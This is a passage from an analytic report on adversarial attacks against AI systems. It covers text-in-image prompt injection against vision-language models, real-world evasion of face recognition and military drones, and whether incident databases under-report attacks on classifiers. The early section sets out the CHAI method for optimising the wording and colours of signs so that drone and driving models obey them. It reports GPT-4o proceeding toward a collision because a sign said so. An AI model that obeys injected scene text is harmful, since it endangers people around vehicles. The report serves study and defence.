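Attacks that use readable text in a picture work through a different mechanism. Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, drew instructions onto images to make models abandon the user's task for one of the attacker's. The attack succeeded 15.8% of the time against GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI. It worked only on models that were good at recognising characters and following instructions, so improving those two skills can make a model easier to attack.

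*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to drones and vehicles. The attacker places a printed sign in view of the machine's camera. The attacker does not know the model's parameters, but can query the model beforehand and knows the written prompt that the machine's software gives the model.

A sign with any plausible command is not enough. In one test, GPT-4o saw pedestrians on a crossing and decided to stop despite a sign reading "Proceed", but a sign with the same word in different colours made it go. The attack therefore searches for both wording and appearance:

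1. A second language model proposes a short phrase.
2. The program adds the phrase as a sign to several pictures of the scene and queries the target model.
3. It reports the result to the second model, which proposes another phrase, until there is a list of about ten.
4. The program tries random combinations of phrases and colours, keeps the most successful, and draws the next batch mostly from similar ones.

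Like an adversarial patch, the sign covers part of the picture, but the attacker searches over words and colours rather than individual pixels.

Burbano and colleagues tested three tasks. In the first, a drone had to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing. The second used DriveLM, a driving system that asks a model a series of questions about camera pictures and then chooses an action. The third used CloudTrack, which lets a drone search for an object the user describes in words. The table gives the share of pictures for which the model returned the attacker's answer. None of these pictures were used to design the signs.

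| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

On the pictures used to design the signs, GPT-4o's rates were 72.8% for drone landings and 81.8% for DriveLM. (The Decoder gives 68.1% for the landings, a figure from the paper's first version.) InternVL, a smaller open model, often gave the attacker's answer without any sign, so the signs added only 18 percentage points on DriveLM. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better reading, which agrees with Kimura and colleagues' finding.

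The wording of the signs mattered more than their appearance. In the landing tests with GPT-4o, poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time, well-chosen words in plain colours 25.5%, and well-chosen words in optimised colours 72.8%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked on DriveLM, so an attacker could choose a language that few passers-by read.

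The team also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic car, with another vehicle directly in front of it. GPT-4o chose to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the other vehicle and in 92.5% with the sign beside the route, compared with 4.3% without a sign. These figures count decisions about photographs, not collisions. In one explanation, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but then took the words "PROCEED ONWARD" to mean that it was safe. Burbano and colleagues tested general-purpose models and left models trained for driving to future work.

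An ordinary pixel patch, tested on the landing task for comparison, succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture and 40% when it covered 64%. Words seem far more effective than pixels, but the patch test used a third model, LLaVA, so the rates are not directly comparable. A better-designed patch might also succeed more often.

Some of these signs contain commands, and others contain false information. Following the command "PROCEED ONWARD" is prompt injection in the usual sense. "Safe to land" is a false statement about a roof, and in the CloudTrack test the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car were a false label, which might have deceived a person too. Perfectly separating instructions from data would stop the commands but not the false information, because a model has good reason to use written information about a scene.

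A vehicle also cannot ignore text, because it needs to read road signs and the boards that construction workers hold up. Requiring proof of who put up each sign would work on a closed site but not on a public street. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the machine has to judge whether an instruction suits its surroundings and task. Their results suggest that GPT-4o often could not do this even when it had detected the danger.

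### Where vision-language models strain the NIST categories

NIST classifies attacks on predictive systems by three objectives. For generative systems, which produce content such as text or images, it adds a fourth, misuse, which covers attacks that get around restrictions on what a model may produce. Classifiers have no equivalent because none of their possible labels is forbidden.

Vassilev and colleagues' terms for attacks on language models depend on who the attacker is. In a direct prompting attack, such as a jailbreak, the attacker is the system's main user. In an "indirect prompt injection", such as the bread recipe, the attacker is a third party who controls a document, web page or other resource that the model will read. Vassilev and colleagues also use "direct prompt injection" when a user's own prompt overrides the developer's instructions, so the word "injection" alone does not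 identify the attacker.

Vision-language models fit both categories of the scheme. They are generative because they produce text, but software often uses them for prediction. CloudTrack, for example, uses its model to give a yes-or-no answer on whether a car belongs to a particular police department. Replacing that model with a conventional classifier would move the system from the generative category to the predictive one, although its job would be the same.

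The attacks are also hard to categorize. A CHAI command fits indirect prompt injection well if a street counts as a resource that the attacker can alter. NVIDIA's traffic light attack uses PGD on pixels, which NIST calls evasion when the target is a classifier. But NIST's index of attacks on generative systems has no entry for evasion. The nearest entry is prompt injection, even though the picture contains no instruction.

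The label matters because it suggests which defence to try. A filter that looks for written commands could catch a CHAI sign but would miss the perturbed traffic light. Adversarial training on small pixel changes might help with the traffic light, but it would not teach a model when to disregard a sign. Tests of a vision-language model therefore need to include both attacks.

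## Have such attacks been used outside research?

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks above, and none of them intended harm. Evidence that such attacks are a practical danger comes in three grades. A researcher demonstration shows that an attack works on a real product. In simple evasion, a real adversary, such as a fraudster or an army, tries to fool a model with ordinary means like paint, blurring or somebody else's photograph. In an optimised attack, a real adversary uses gradients, a surrogate model or an automated series of queries to compute a perturbation.

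MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI systems. As Eykholt and colleagues explain, some of its case studies come from real incidents and others from security teams testing a system. A listing therefore doesn't mean an attack harmed anyone.

### Demonstrations on live products

The tests on commercial cars and drones are researcher demonstrations. So are these cases:

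- Researchers at Silent Break Security carried out the attack on Proofpoint's e-mail protection. They trained their surrogate on scores that the company had attached to the headers of scanned e-mails.
- Researchers at Kaspersky attacked the company's own malware detector. They submitted data about harmless and malicious files, trained a surrogate on the detector's answers, and used it to create malicious samples that evaded detection.
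- MITRE's own test team fooled a commercial face-identification service with a physical attack. The team also used ordinary hacking methods, such as finding valid accounts, according to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, a copy of the ATLAS record.
- A team at iProov, a biometrics company, used face-swapping software and a virtual camera to pass a mobile identity check under a false identity. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reports that this took place in a test environment.
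- Researchers made stickers for road surfaces that caused a Tesla's driving software to steer into the opposite lane. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an article from The Economist, mentions the project.

The Proofpoint and Kaspersky cases show that surrogate models can work against commercial products. But both attacks relied on querying the product freely, and Proofpoint also revealed its scores by mistake. Eykholt and colleagues also review an ATLAS case about the face-recognition company Clearview AI. Researchers found that a misconfigured server exposed the company's source code and security credentials, which an attacker could have used to obtain information about the model. The case describes no attack on the model itself, so it is at most a demonstration by researchers of how an attack might begin.

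### Fraud against face recognition

The most costly of the criminal cases took place in China. Starting in 2018, two people used other people's faces to get into a local government tax system. They used a deepfake app to turn high-definition photographs, which were easy to obtain, into lifelike video. A modified phone then sent the video to the face-recognition software in place of the camera's picture. The software accepted it, and the pair issued fake invoices through a shell company. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, they collected $77 million.

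PromptRiskDB labels the case an incident, a label it does not give MITRE's own test. But the evidence is weaker than the number of accounts suggests, because both AVID and Eykholt et al. rely on ATLAS. *The Living Dead*, a 2023 talk at the Black Hat security conference, provides some support. It lists a 2020 prosecution for fake tax invoices that matches the case, but does not give the amount.

The talk also mentions two young men who got past a local bank's face recognition in 2019 and created 76 fake accounts. The tools were cheap on the black market, where a set of identity photographs cost $5, software with video lessons on animating them $300, and a phone modified for the purpose $250, or $555 for one of each.

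The tax fraud is simple evasion, even though AVID files it under "adversarial example". The video showed the victim's face, so a face classifier that matched it to the victim was correct. The mistake was accepting the video as a live person in front of the camera. Adversarial training against small pixel changes would not have prevented this, but verifying that the pictures came from the phone's own camera might have.

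### Tyres and zebra stripes

In autumn 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base with tyres laid across their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare an infrared picture of the target with stored data. Its main evidence is a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. In September 2024 she said that tyres on a plane's wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise the plane from above.

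Moore does not mention Russia or a particular weapon in the quoted remarks, so The War Zone made the link to Russian bombers and missiles. Some observers thought the tyres might also give physical protection against drones. A missile that compares pictures with stored data may not contain a learned classifier. The tyres were probably a simple attempt at evasion, but it is unknown whether they worked.

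Russia has tried similar tricks elsewhere. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires to Protect Its Bombers From Attack* describes warships with large areas of dark paint that broke up their outlines. Russia also painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines on the ground at some bases, apparently to draw missiles towards empty concrete. These are also simple evasion, though the painted outlines were meant to create a false target instead of hiding a real one.

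The black and white stripes that appeared on Russian trucks in 2026 are a clearer attempt to fool a learned model. Ukraine had been attacking supply routes with the Hornet, a US-made drone whose software can help find targets. According to Aktuálně.cz's *Proč ruské Kamazy vypadají jako zebry*, Ukrainian operators trained its guidance on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, explains that the paint makes a truck look different from those in the training data. The painters can try this without access to the drone's model, by guessing that it has never been trained on a striped truck.

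None of these reports describes a truck that escaped because of its stripes, and there are good reasons to doubt that many did:

- A person usually makes the final decision, and the stripes make a truck easier for a person to spot.
- Paint may have little effect on a thermal camera, as Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* points out.
- Ukraine can retrain its models on pictures of striped trucks.

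The human decision is a limited safeguard. RFE/RL reports that a Hornet operator may choose from objects that the software has flagged, which could let one person supervise several drones. If the software misses a striped truck, the operator may never look at it.

Retraining also takes time. Humphreys estimates that retraining would need thousands of images, and Russia could then change the pattern. A truck with a swirling design has already appeared. Moore described the same problem with the tyres. Updating a model might take six months, and an adversary could put something else on the wings the next day.

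The stripes are therefore simple evasion too. Someone could have optimised the pattern on a surrogate detector, but nothing in the reports suggests it.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore given low priority to defences against adversarial examples. The idea came from a research seminar in July 2022, where several people from industry said that real attackers guess.

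Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In one month the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small number of the others, the researchers found tricks that attackers have used for decades. Eykholt and colleagues list these tricks as blurring, cropping and misspelling. These pages are the best evidence of simple evasion because they came from a detector in daily use.

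Facebook's layered spam detector helps explain why attackers might prefer such tricks. Its final decision combines several layers and doesn't come immediately. A spammer may not find out which change made a message fail, or even that a learned model was involved, and so has little feedback for estimating a gradient.

In a 2021 contest, teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the top teams to submit its solution. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, which would make the winner's attack seem to take less effort even though it was submitted later.

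Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted the cost of people's work.

Their economic argument can be put as a simple condition. An optimised attack is worth the trouble if

m × (p₂ − p₁) × V > extra cost

where m is the number of targets, V is what the attacker gains from each success, and p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the simple trick and the optimised attack. Suppose each success is worth $1,000, the simple trick works half the time, the optimised attack works 90% of the time, and developing it costs an extra $20,000. It then adds $400 per target, so the attacker needs more than 50 targets to profit. If a better detector reduces the simple trick's success rate to 10%, the number falls to 25. Attackers may therefore turn to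 optimisation as defences against simple tricks improve.

The extra resources these attacks need are mostly people's time. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious common mark takes more resources than the optimisation. AI agents can already write working attacks on some published defences, so the time needed may fall.

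### Later tests of the argument

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a demonstration by researchers, responds directly to the argument. Its attack uses the gradient to choose which changes to try, as the search for jailbreak strings does. The paper suggests that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same procedure but choose the changes at random. If so, criminals might find the same weaknesses without computing gradients, though a random search may take longer.

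*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) supports Apruzzese and colleagues on network intrusion detection. An outsider normally can't query such a model or access its gradients. The measurements it uses also depend on one another, so an attacker can't alter each one freely, as with pixels. The paper repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and co-workers instead of reporting a new search, so it adds little to the evidence.

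### What can an absence of cases show?

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients to optimise their attacks, and call for forensic methods that could identify adversarial examples.

How much a clean record means depends on how often investigators would notice an attack and make it public. If there have been k optimised attacks and each has an independent chance q of becoming known, the chance that none is known is

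(1 − q)ᵏ

If each attack had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming publicly known, the chance that none would be known is 37% for 100 attacks and only about 0.004% for 1,000. The absence of known attacks would then be strong evidence against widespread use but weak evidence against occasional use. If each attack had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming known, there would be about a 90% chance that none of 1,000 attacks would be known.

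The chance of identifying an attack on an image classifier may be very low. A faint perturbation can look like an ordinary error, and an investigator would need the exact picture the model received, which a car or drone may not have stored. A bank that loses money to a fake account also has more reason to investigate than the owner of a camera that mislabels one picture.

The phishing data avoids some of these problems because the researchers examined the inputs themselves. Apruzzese and colleagues published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. If those were a random sample of such pages and none was optimised, optimised pages could still make up as much as about 3% of the total, at the usual 95% confidence. The choice of pages is a bigger problem, because the researchers looked at cases where the detector was uncertain. A strong adversarial example can make a model confidently wrong, as FGSM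 did with handwritten digits. A phishing page optimised to do that would have passed as harmless and never reached the experts.

All the adversaries in these cases targeted pictures, video or web pages, and none attacked a radio-signal classifier. The lack of radio cases is weaker evidence about radio than the phishing data is about websites, because an army that had fooled an enemy's modulation classifier would have good reason to keep it secret, and the enemy might blame the errors on noise or a weak signal.

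Conventional attacks on radio are well documented. They include jamming and spoofing, in which a transmitter imitates another signal, such as a satellite navigation signal. Neither requires the target to use a learned classifier. Jamming may also have made attacks on vision more attractive. According to Business Standard, drones that find targets by image recognition depend less on constant human control and are harder to stop by conventional electronic warfare. Russian crews have started using paint against such drones.

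## Does attention to language-model incidents hide attacks on other systems?

One possible reason for the lack of reported attacks on radio-signal classifiers is that journalists, security teams and the people who maintain incident databases are too busy with chatbots and AI agents to notice attacks on other systems. This is plausible, but a large number of language-model stories is not enough to establish it.

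### A claim that can be tested

Let N be the number of attacks on one kind of system in a year, and R the number that become public. The reporting rate is r = R/N. Attacks on classifiers are under-reported, compared with those on language models, if

r_classifier / r_language = (R_classifier / R_language) ÷ (N_classifier / N_language) < 1

Suppose the public record contains 20 attacks on classifiers and 80 on language models. If attackers target both equally often, an attack on a classifier is a quarter as likely to be recorded as one on a language model, so attacks on classifiers are under-reported. If they target classifiers a tenth as often, an attack on a classifier is 2.5 times as likely to be recorded, so attacks on language models are under-reported. The answer may change if we compare the harm done instead of the number of attacks, since one crash can matter more than thousands of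 jailbreaks that produce an insult.

If attention to language-model incidents causes attacks on image and radio-signal classifiers to go unreported, the number of reported classifier attacks should fall as language-model reports increase, even though attackers are as active as before. If classifier attacks only become a smaller share of all reports, language-model reports may have increased the total without reducing the number of classifier reports.

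News coverage also mixes three kinds of event:

- attacks on language models, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks
- harm that language models cause or help people to cause
- attacks on classifiers

Most of the big stories of 2026 are about harm caused by language models. In July, for example, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Incident Database also has an entry on people who used Anthropic's Claude model to run influence operations, test leaked passwords and develop malware. Neither case is evidence of how often people attack language models, because the agents carried out the break-in and Claude was used as a tool.

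Some incidents could be counted under either generative AI or classifiers, depending on whether they are sorted by the tool used or the system attacked. For example, criminals have bought a tool called ProKYC, which generates false identity documents and deepfake videos to get past face recognition.

### What the incident databases count

According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database contained 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports in March 2026, or about four reports per incident. The total is much too broad for this question because it includes accidents, such as an autonomous car killing a pedestrian. But each entry names the system involved, and some have codes for the technical cause, so a researcher could pick out the attacks and sort them by the type of system attacked. Comparing the average number of reports per incident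 for attacks on classifiers and attacks on language models that did similar harm would directly test whether journalists neglect one of them.

MIT runs a tracker that uses a language model to sort these incidents by cause and severity. As MIT warns, the underlying database relies on submissions, so the tracker cannot include attacks that nobody submitted.

Other counts exclude classifiers by design. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of language-model risk. It put anything else, such as a biased hiring tool or a surveillance drone, in an "out of scope" category, where an attack on a road-sign classifier would also belong. About 95% of the incidents came from databases of software vulnerabilities, which are poorly suited to recording a weakness that a network learns from its training data.

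Adversa AI, which sells AI security services and so has a commercial interest in the subject, states that 70.6% of incidents involve generative AI. The share of attacks on generative AI may be lower, because "involve" could also cover cases like ProKYC.

### A tally of ATLAS cases

MITRE ATLAS describes each case in enough detail to identify the victim. The table below is this report's own tally of the first 38 case studies in the July 2026 release (CS0000 to CS0037), grouped by the main system under attack. Chatbots and translation services count as language models. Systems that read pictures or check faces form one group, and detectors of malware, spam or suspicious traffic form another. The last column gives the cases that MITRE labels "incident" rather than "exercise".

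| Main target | Added October 2020 to February 2022 | Added March 2023 to November 2025 | Total | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image or face systems | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Other classifiers | 7 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Radio-signal classifiers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language models | 3 | 12 | 15 | 2 |
| Software, hosting or data | 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

Classifiers of all kinds account for 12 of the first 16 cases but only 4 of the next 22. Their number fell even though the second period was about twice as long. The crowding-out explanation predicts this drop.

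A more ordinary explanation is that MITRE started the collection with a backlog of older cases, some from 2019 or earlier, when there were few language-model products to attack. Researchers then moved on to the new chatbots, and attackers may have done the same. The tally can't show whether attacks fell or only the reporting of them did.

The last column shows that only 2 of the 15 language-model cases are incidents, compared with 6 of the 16 classifier cases. The other 13 language-model cases are exercises, mostly by researchers who showed that an attack was possible. These counts are evidence against the idea that language models dominate because they suffer the most real attacks. Much of the recent growth in language-model cases therefore reflects how easy these systems are to test.

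However, few of the six classifier incidents resemble the attacks in research papers. One was the Clearview AI code leak. Three were identity frauds, including one by a man who wore the same wig in his selfie and on a forged driving licence, and who collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. In another incident, someone flooded a virus-sharing service with altered copies of one ransomware program. The phishing case is the closest to an adversarial example. Altered logos fooled one image classifier, but other parts of the detector caught the pages.

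The two language-model incidents don't resemble prompt injection either. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to post abuse, and in 2024, criminals used stolen credentials to access paid models.

A few coding decisions are debatable. For example, the virus-sharing service could count as data instead of a classifier. The dates are also imperfect, since one entry has a creation date ten months before the event it describes. Neither problem changes the overall pattern, but newer cases could. EC-Council, a training company, puts the total at 57 case studies. If that is right, classifiers' share of the whole collection could be anywhere from 28% to 61%, depending on how many of the 19 cases outside the tally involve classifiers.

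### Why attacks on classifiers may go unreported

Many attacks on classifiers would be hard to tell from ordinary faults. They would also happen inside cars, cameras or weapons, whose owners may have good reasons not to disclose the attacks. By contrast, anyone with a chatbot account can try a prompt and post a screenshot of the answer.

Chatbots also usually run on their provider's servers, which lets the provider look for abuse. Anthropic found the misuse of Claude in March 2025 and published a report in April, and the report then became an entry in the AI Incident Database. A camera maker, by contrast, may never receive the pictures its classifier got wrong.

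Databases built from news reports reflect what interests journalists. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, builds its AI incident monitor from news articles. The OECD (2025) recorded AI browsers' vulnerability to prompt injection as a "hazard" in *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI*, although the coverage reported no specific harm. By that standard, each successful test attack on a commercial car or drone would also be a hazard. A fair comparison between language models and other systems has to apply the same threshold to both.

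OWASP (2025), a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, limits its regular round-up of incidents to generative AI. In *MITRE ATLAS*, a September 2025 talk on real-world attacks, Liaghati (2025) took her examples of recent malicious attacks from generative AI and the computers that host AI systems. Readers who rely on such sources will learn little about attacks on classifiers, though the choice of examples may reflect what attackers were doing.

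Records can also be slow to appear. MITRE added a prompt-injection attack on a mathematics app about a month after it happened, but took almost three years to add the phishing logos. It took 15 months to add an attack on the assistant in Slack, a workplace messaging service, so long delays are not limited to attacks on classifiers. MITRE (2026) has since made submissions easier and moved to monthly releases.

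### Reasons for doubt

The simplest explanation for the larger number of language-model reports is that language models are attacked more often. They have far more users, and an attacker needs only a browser. If language models receive a thousand times as many attacks as road-sign classifiers, and attacks on both are equally likely to be reported, we should expect a thousand language-model reports for every classifier report.

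Attackers in the physical world also often have cheaper options, such as jamming a radio link, painting a truck or buying a deepfake kit. These attacks may get plenty of coverage as crime or warfare without anyone recording them as attacks on AI. That would leave a gap in AI incident databases, but coverage of language models would not be the cause.

Attacks on language models also go unrecorded. Lumia Security showed that someone with access to a user's computer could steal login tokens from the desktop apps for Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. According to MITRE, Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational, and Microsoft said the attack did not qualify for an entry in CVE, the main public list of software vulnerabilities. By contrast, the evasion of Proofpoint's e-mail classifier did get a CVE number. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) found that developers on Hugging Face and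 GitHub discuss security problems that CVE does not capture.

Researchers still study attacks on image classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) cites Nicholas Carlini's running archive of papers on adversarial examples as a sign of how large the literature has become. For images, any gap is therefore in public attention rather than research. This argument is weaker for radio, where much of the research still depends on one simulated dataset from 2016. Kapoor and colleagues' survey covers text, images, audio and video but not radio, which is understandable because few general-purpose models accept radio signals.

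The direct evidence that attention is limited is also mixed. The OECD says that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. If so, some of the rise in reported incidents may come from the growth of AI coverage as a whole, and that growth could allow more coverage of attacks on classifiers.

### Do checklists and laws overlook classifiers?

The main reference works still cover attacks on systems other than language models. Vassilev and colleagues cover both predictive and generative systems, and NIST plans to update their taxonomy every year. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes eleven attacks across both kinds of system. OWASP's *Index* to its AI security guide lists evasion and model inversion alongside prompt injection. OWASP's *AI Security References* includes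 separate top-ten lists for machine learning, language models and agents.

The imbalance is clearer in instructions for responding to an attack. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) has six sample playbooks. One deals with poisoned training data, and the others with prompt injection, corrupted memories or document stores, and stolen cloud credentials. None deals with adversarial examples, so a company would find no ready-made procedure there for an attack that makes its cameras miss people.

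Testing tools may be lacking for both language models and computer vision. *AVISE* (2026) describes the two as being at the forefront of AI adoption, but reports a significant gap in automated methods for finding security risks in AI systems.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, they must have measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and "adversarial examples or model evasion". This wording fits classifiers better than chatbots, and it does not mention prompt injection.

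The duty has had little chance to work, however, because the EU has postponed the start date of its rules for high-risk systems. The duty also does not cover many of the targets discussed so far. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own safety legislation. Systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity fall outside the Act's high-risk category for biometrics, so the duty might not cover an identity check like the one in the Chinese tax fraud.

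DARPA, the US military research agency, has funded work on these attacks for years. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), announced in 2019, paid for new defences and public tools to test them. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a team that attacks military AI systems, including through electronic warfare, to find their weaknesses. These programmes are good evidence that specialists have not overlooked the problem. But SABER's most important findings may stay secret, so official attention could grow without adding to the public record.

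### What would settle the question?

Two databases can sometimes reveal how many cases both have missed. If one lists n₁ attacks, another lists n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If one list has 40 attacks, another has 30, and 12 appear in both, the capture-recapture method estimates a total of 100. The two lists together contain 58, so about 42 would be missing from both. Researchers could make this estimate separately for classifiers and language models and compare the results. But the method assumes that the lists are independent, and ATLAS cites the AI Incident Database for several of its cases. Copying increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method also can't count attacks that nobody noticed.

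*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) compares AI companies' policies on reporting security flaws with 320 incidents and 359 research papers. This can show whether companies, researchers and the public record concentrate on the same problems, but it still relies on reported incidents.

Finding the others requires better logs. A workable rule would cover classifiers whose output can trigger a physical action, a payment or access to a system. When such a classifier makes a suspected error, for example when a car brakes for nothing or a person overrules the label, the operator would have to keep:

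- the raw input for ten seconds before and after the event
- the classifier's scores and the version of the model
- what the rest of the system did in response

The input should be saved uncompressed, because compression can remove a faint perturbation. Twenty seconds of input takes up 80 megabytes for a radio receiver that takes a million I/Q samples a second at four bytes each, and about 3.7 gigabytes for a high-definition colour camera at 30 frames a second. That is too much to store all day but manageable for rare events. Cameras also record passers-by, so the rule would need a deadline for deleting the files.

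The AI Act's logging rules would not be enough. They require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but they specifically require the input data only for remote biometric identification, and only when the search finds a match. Someone who avoids being recognised produces no match, so the rules don't specifically require the input data to be kept.

Operators would also have to save a small random sample of ordinary inputs, since a successful attack may not look like an error. An independent laboratory could then examine random samples of the logged errors and the saved inputs. If it found three attacks among 3,000 logged errors, and operators had logged 200,000 errors that year, the estimate would be 200 attacks. With only three cases, though, the true number could be between about 40 and 580. If two attacks had become public, the reporting rate would be about 1%. Language-model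 providers could have samples of their conversations checked in the same way, to estimate the reporting rate for attacks on language models for comparison.

Each confirmed case would need a public entry that names the victim system separately from the attacker's tools, so that readers don't confuse an attack by a language model with an attack on one. The entry should also state how strong the evidence is. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) already defines three levels for attack techniques: "feasible" in research, "demonstrated" on a realistic system, and "realized" by a real attacker. Armed forces are unlikely to publish individual cases, but they could give yearly totals to a parliamentary committee or another oversight body. Without at least those totals, the claim will remain very hard to test for military radio.
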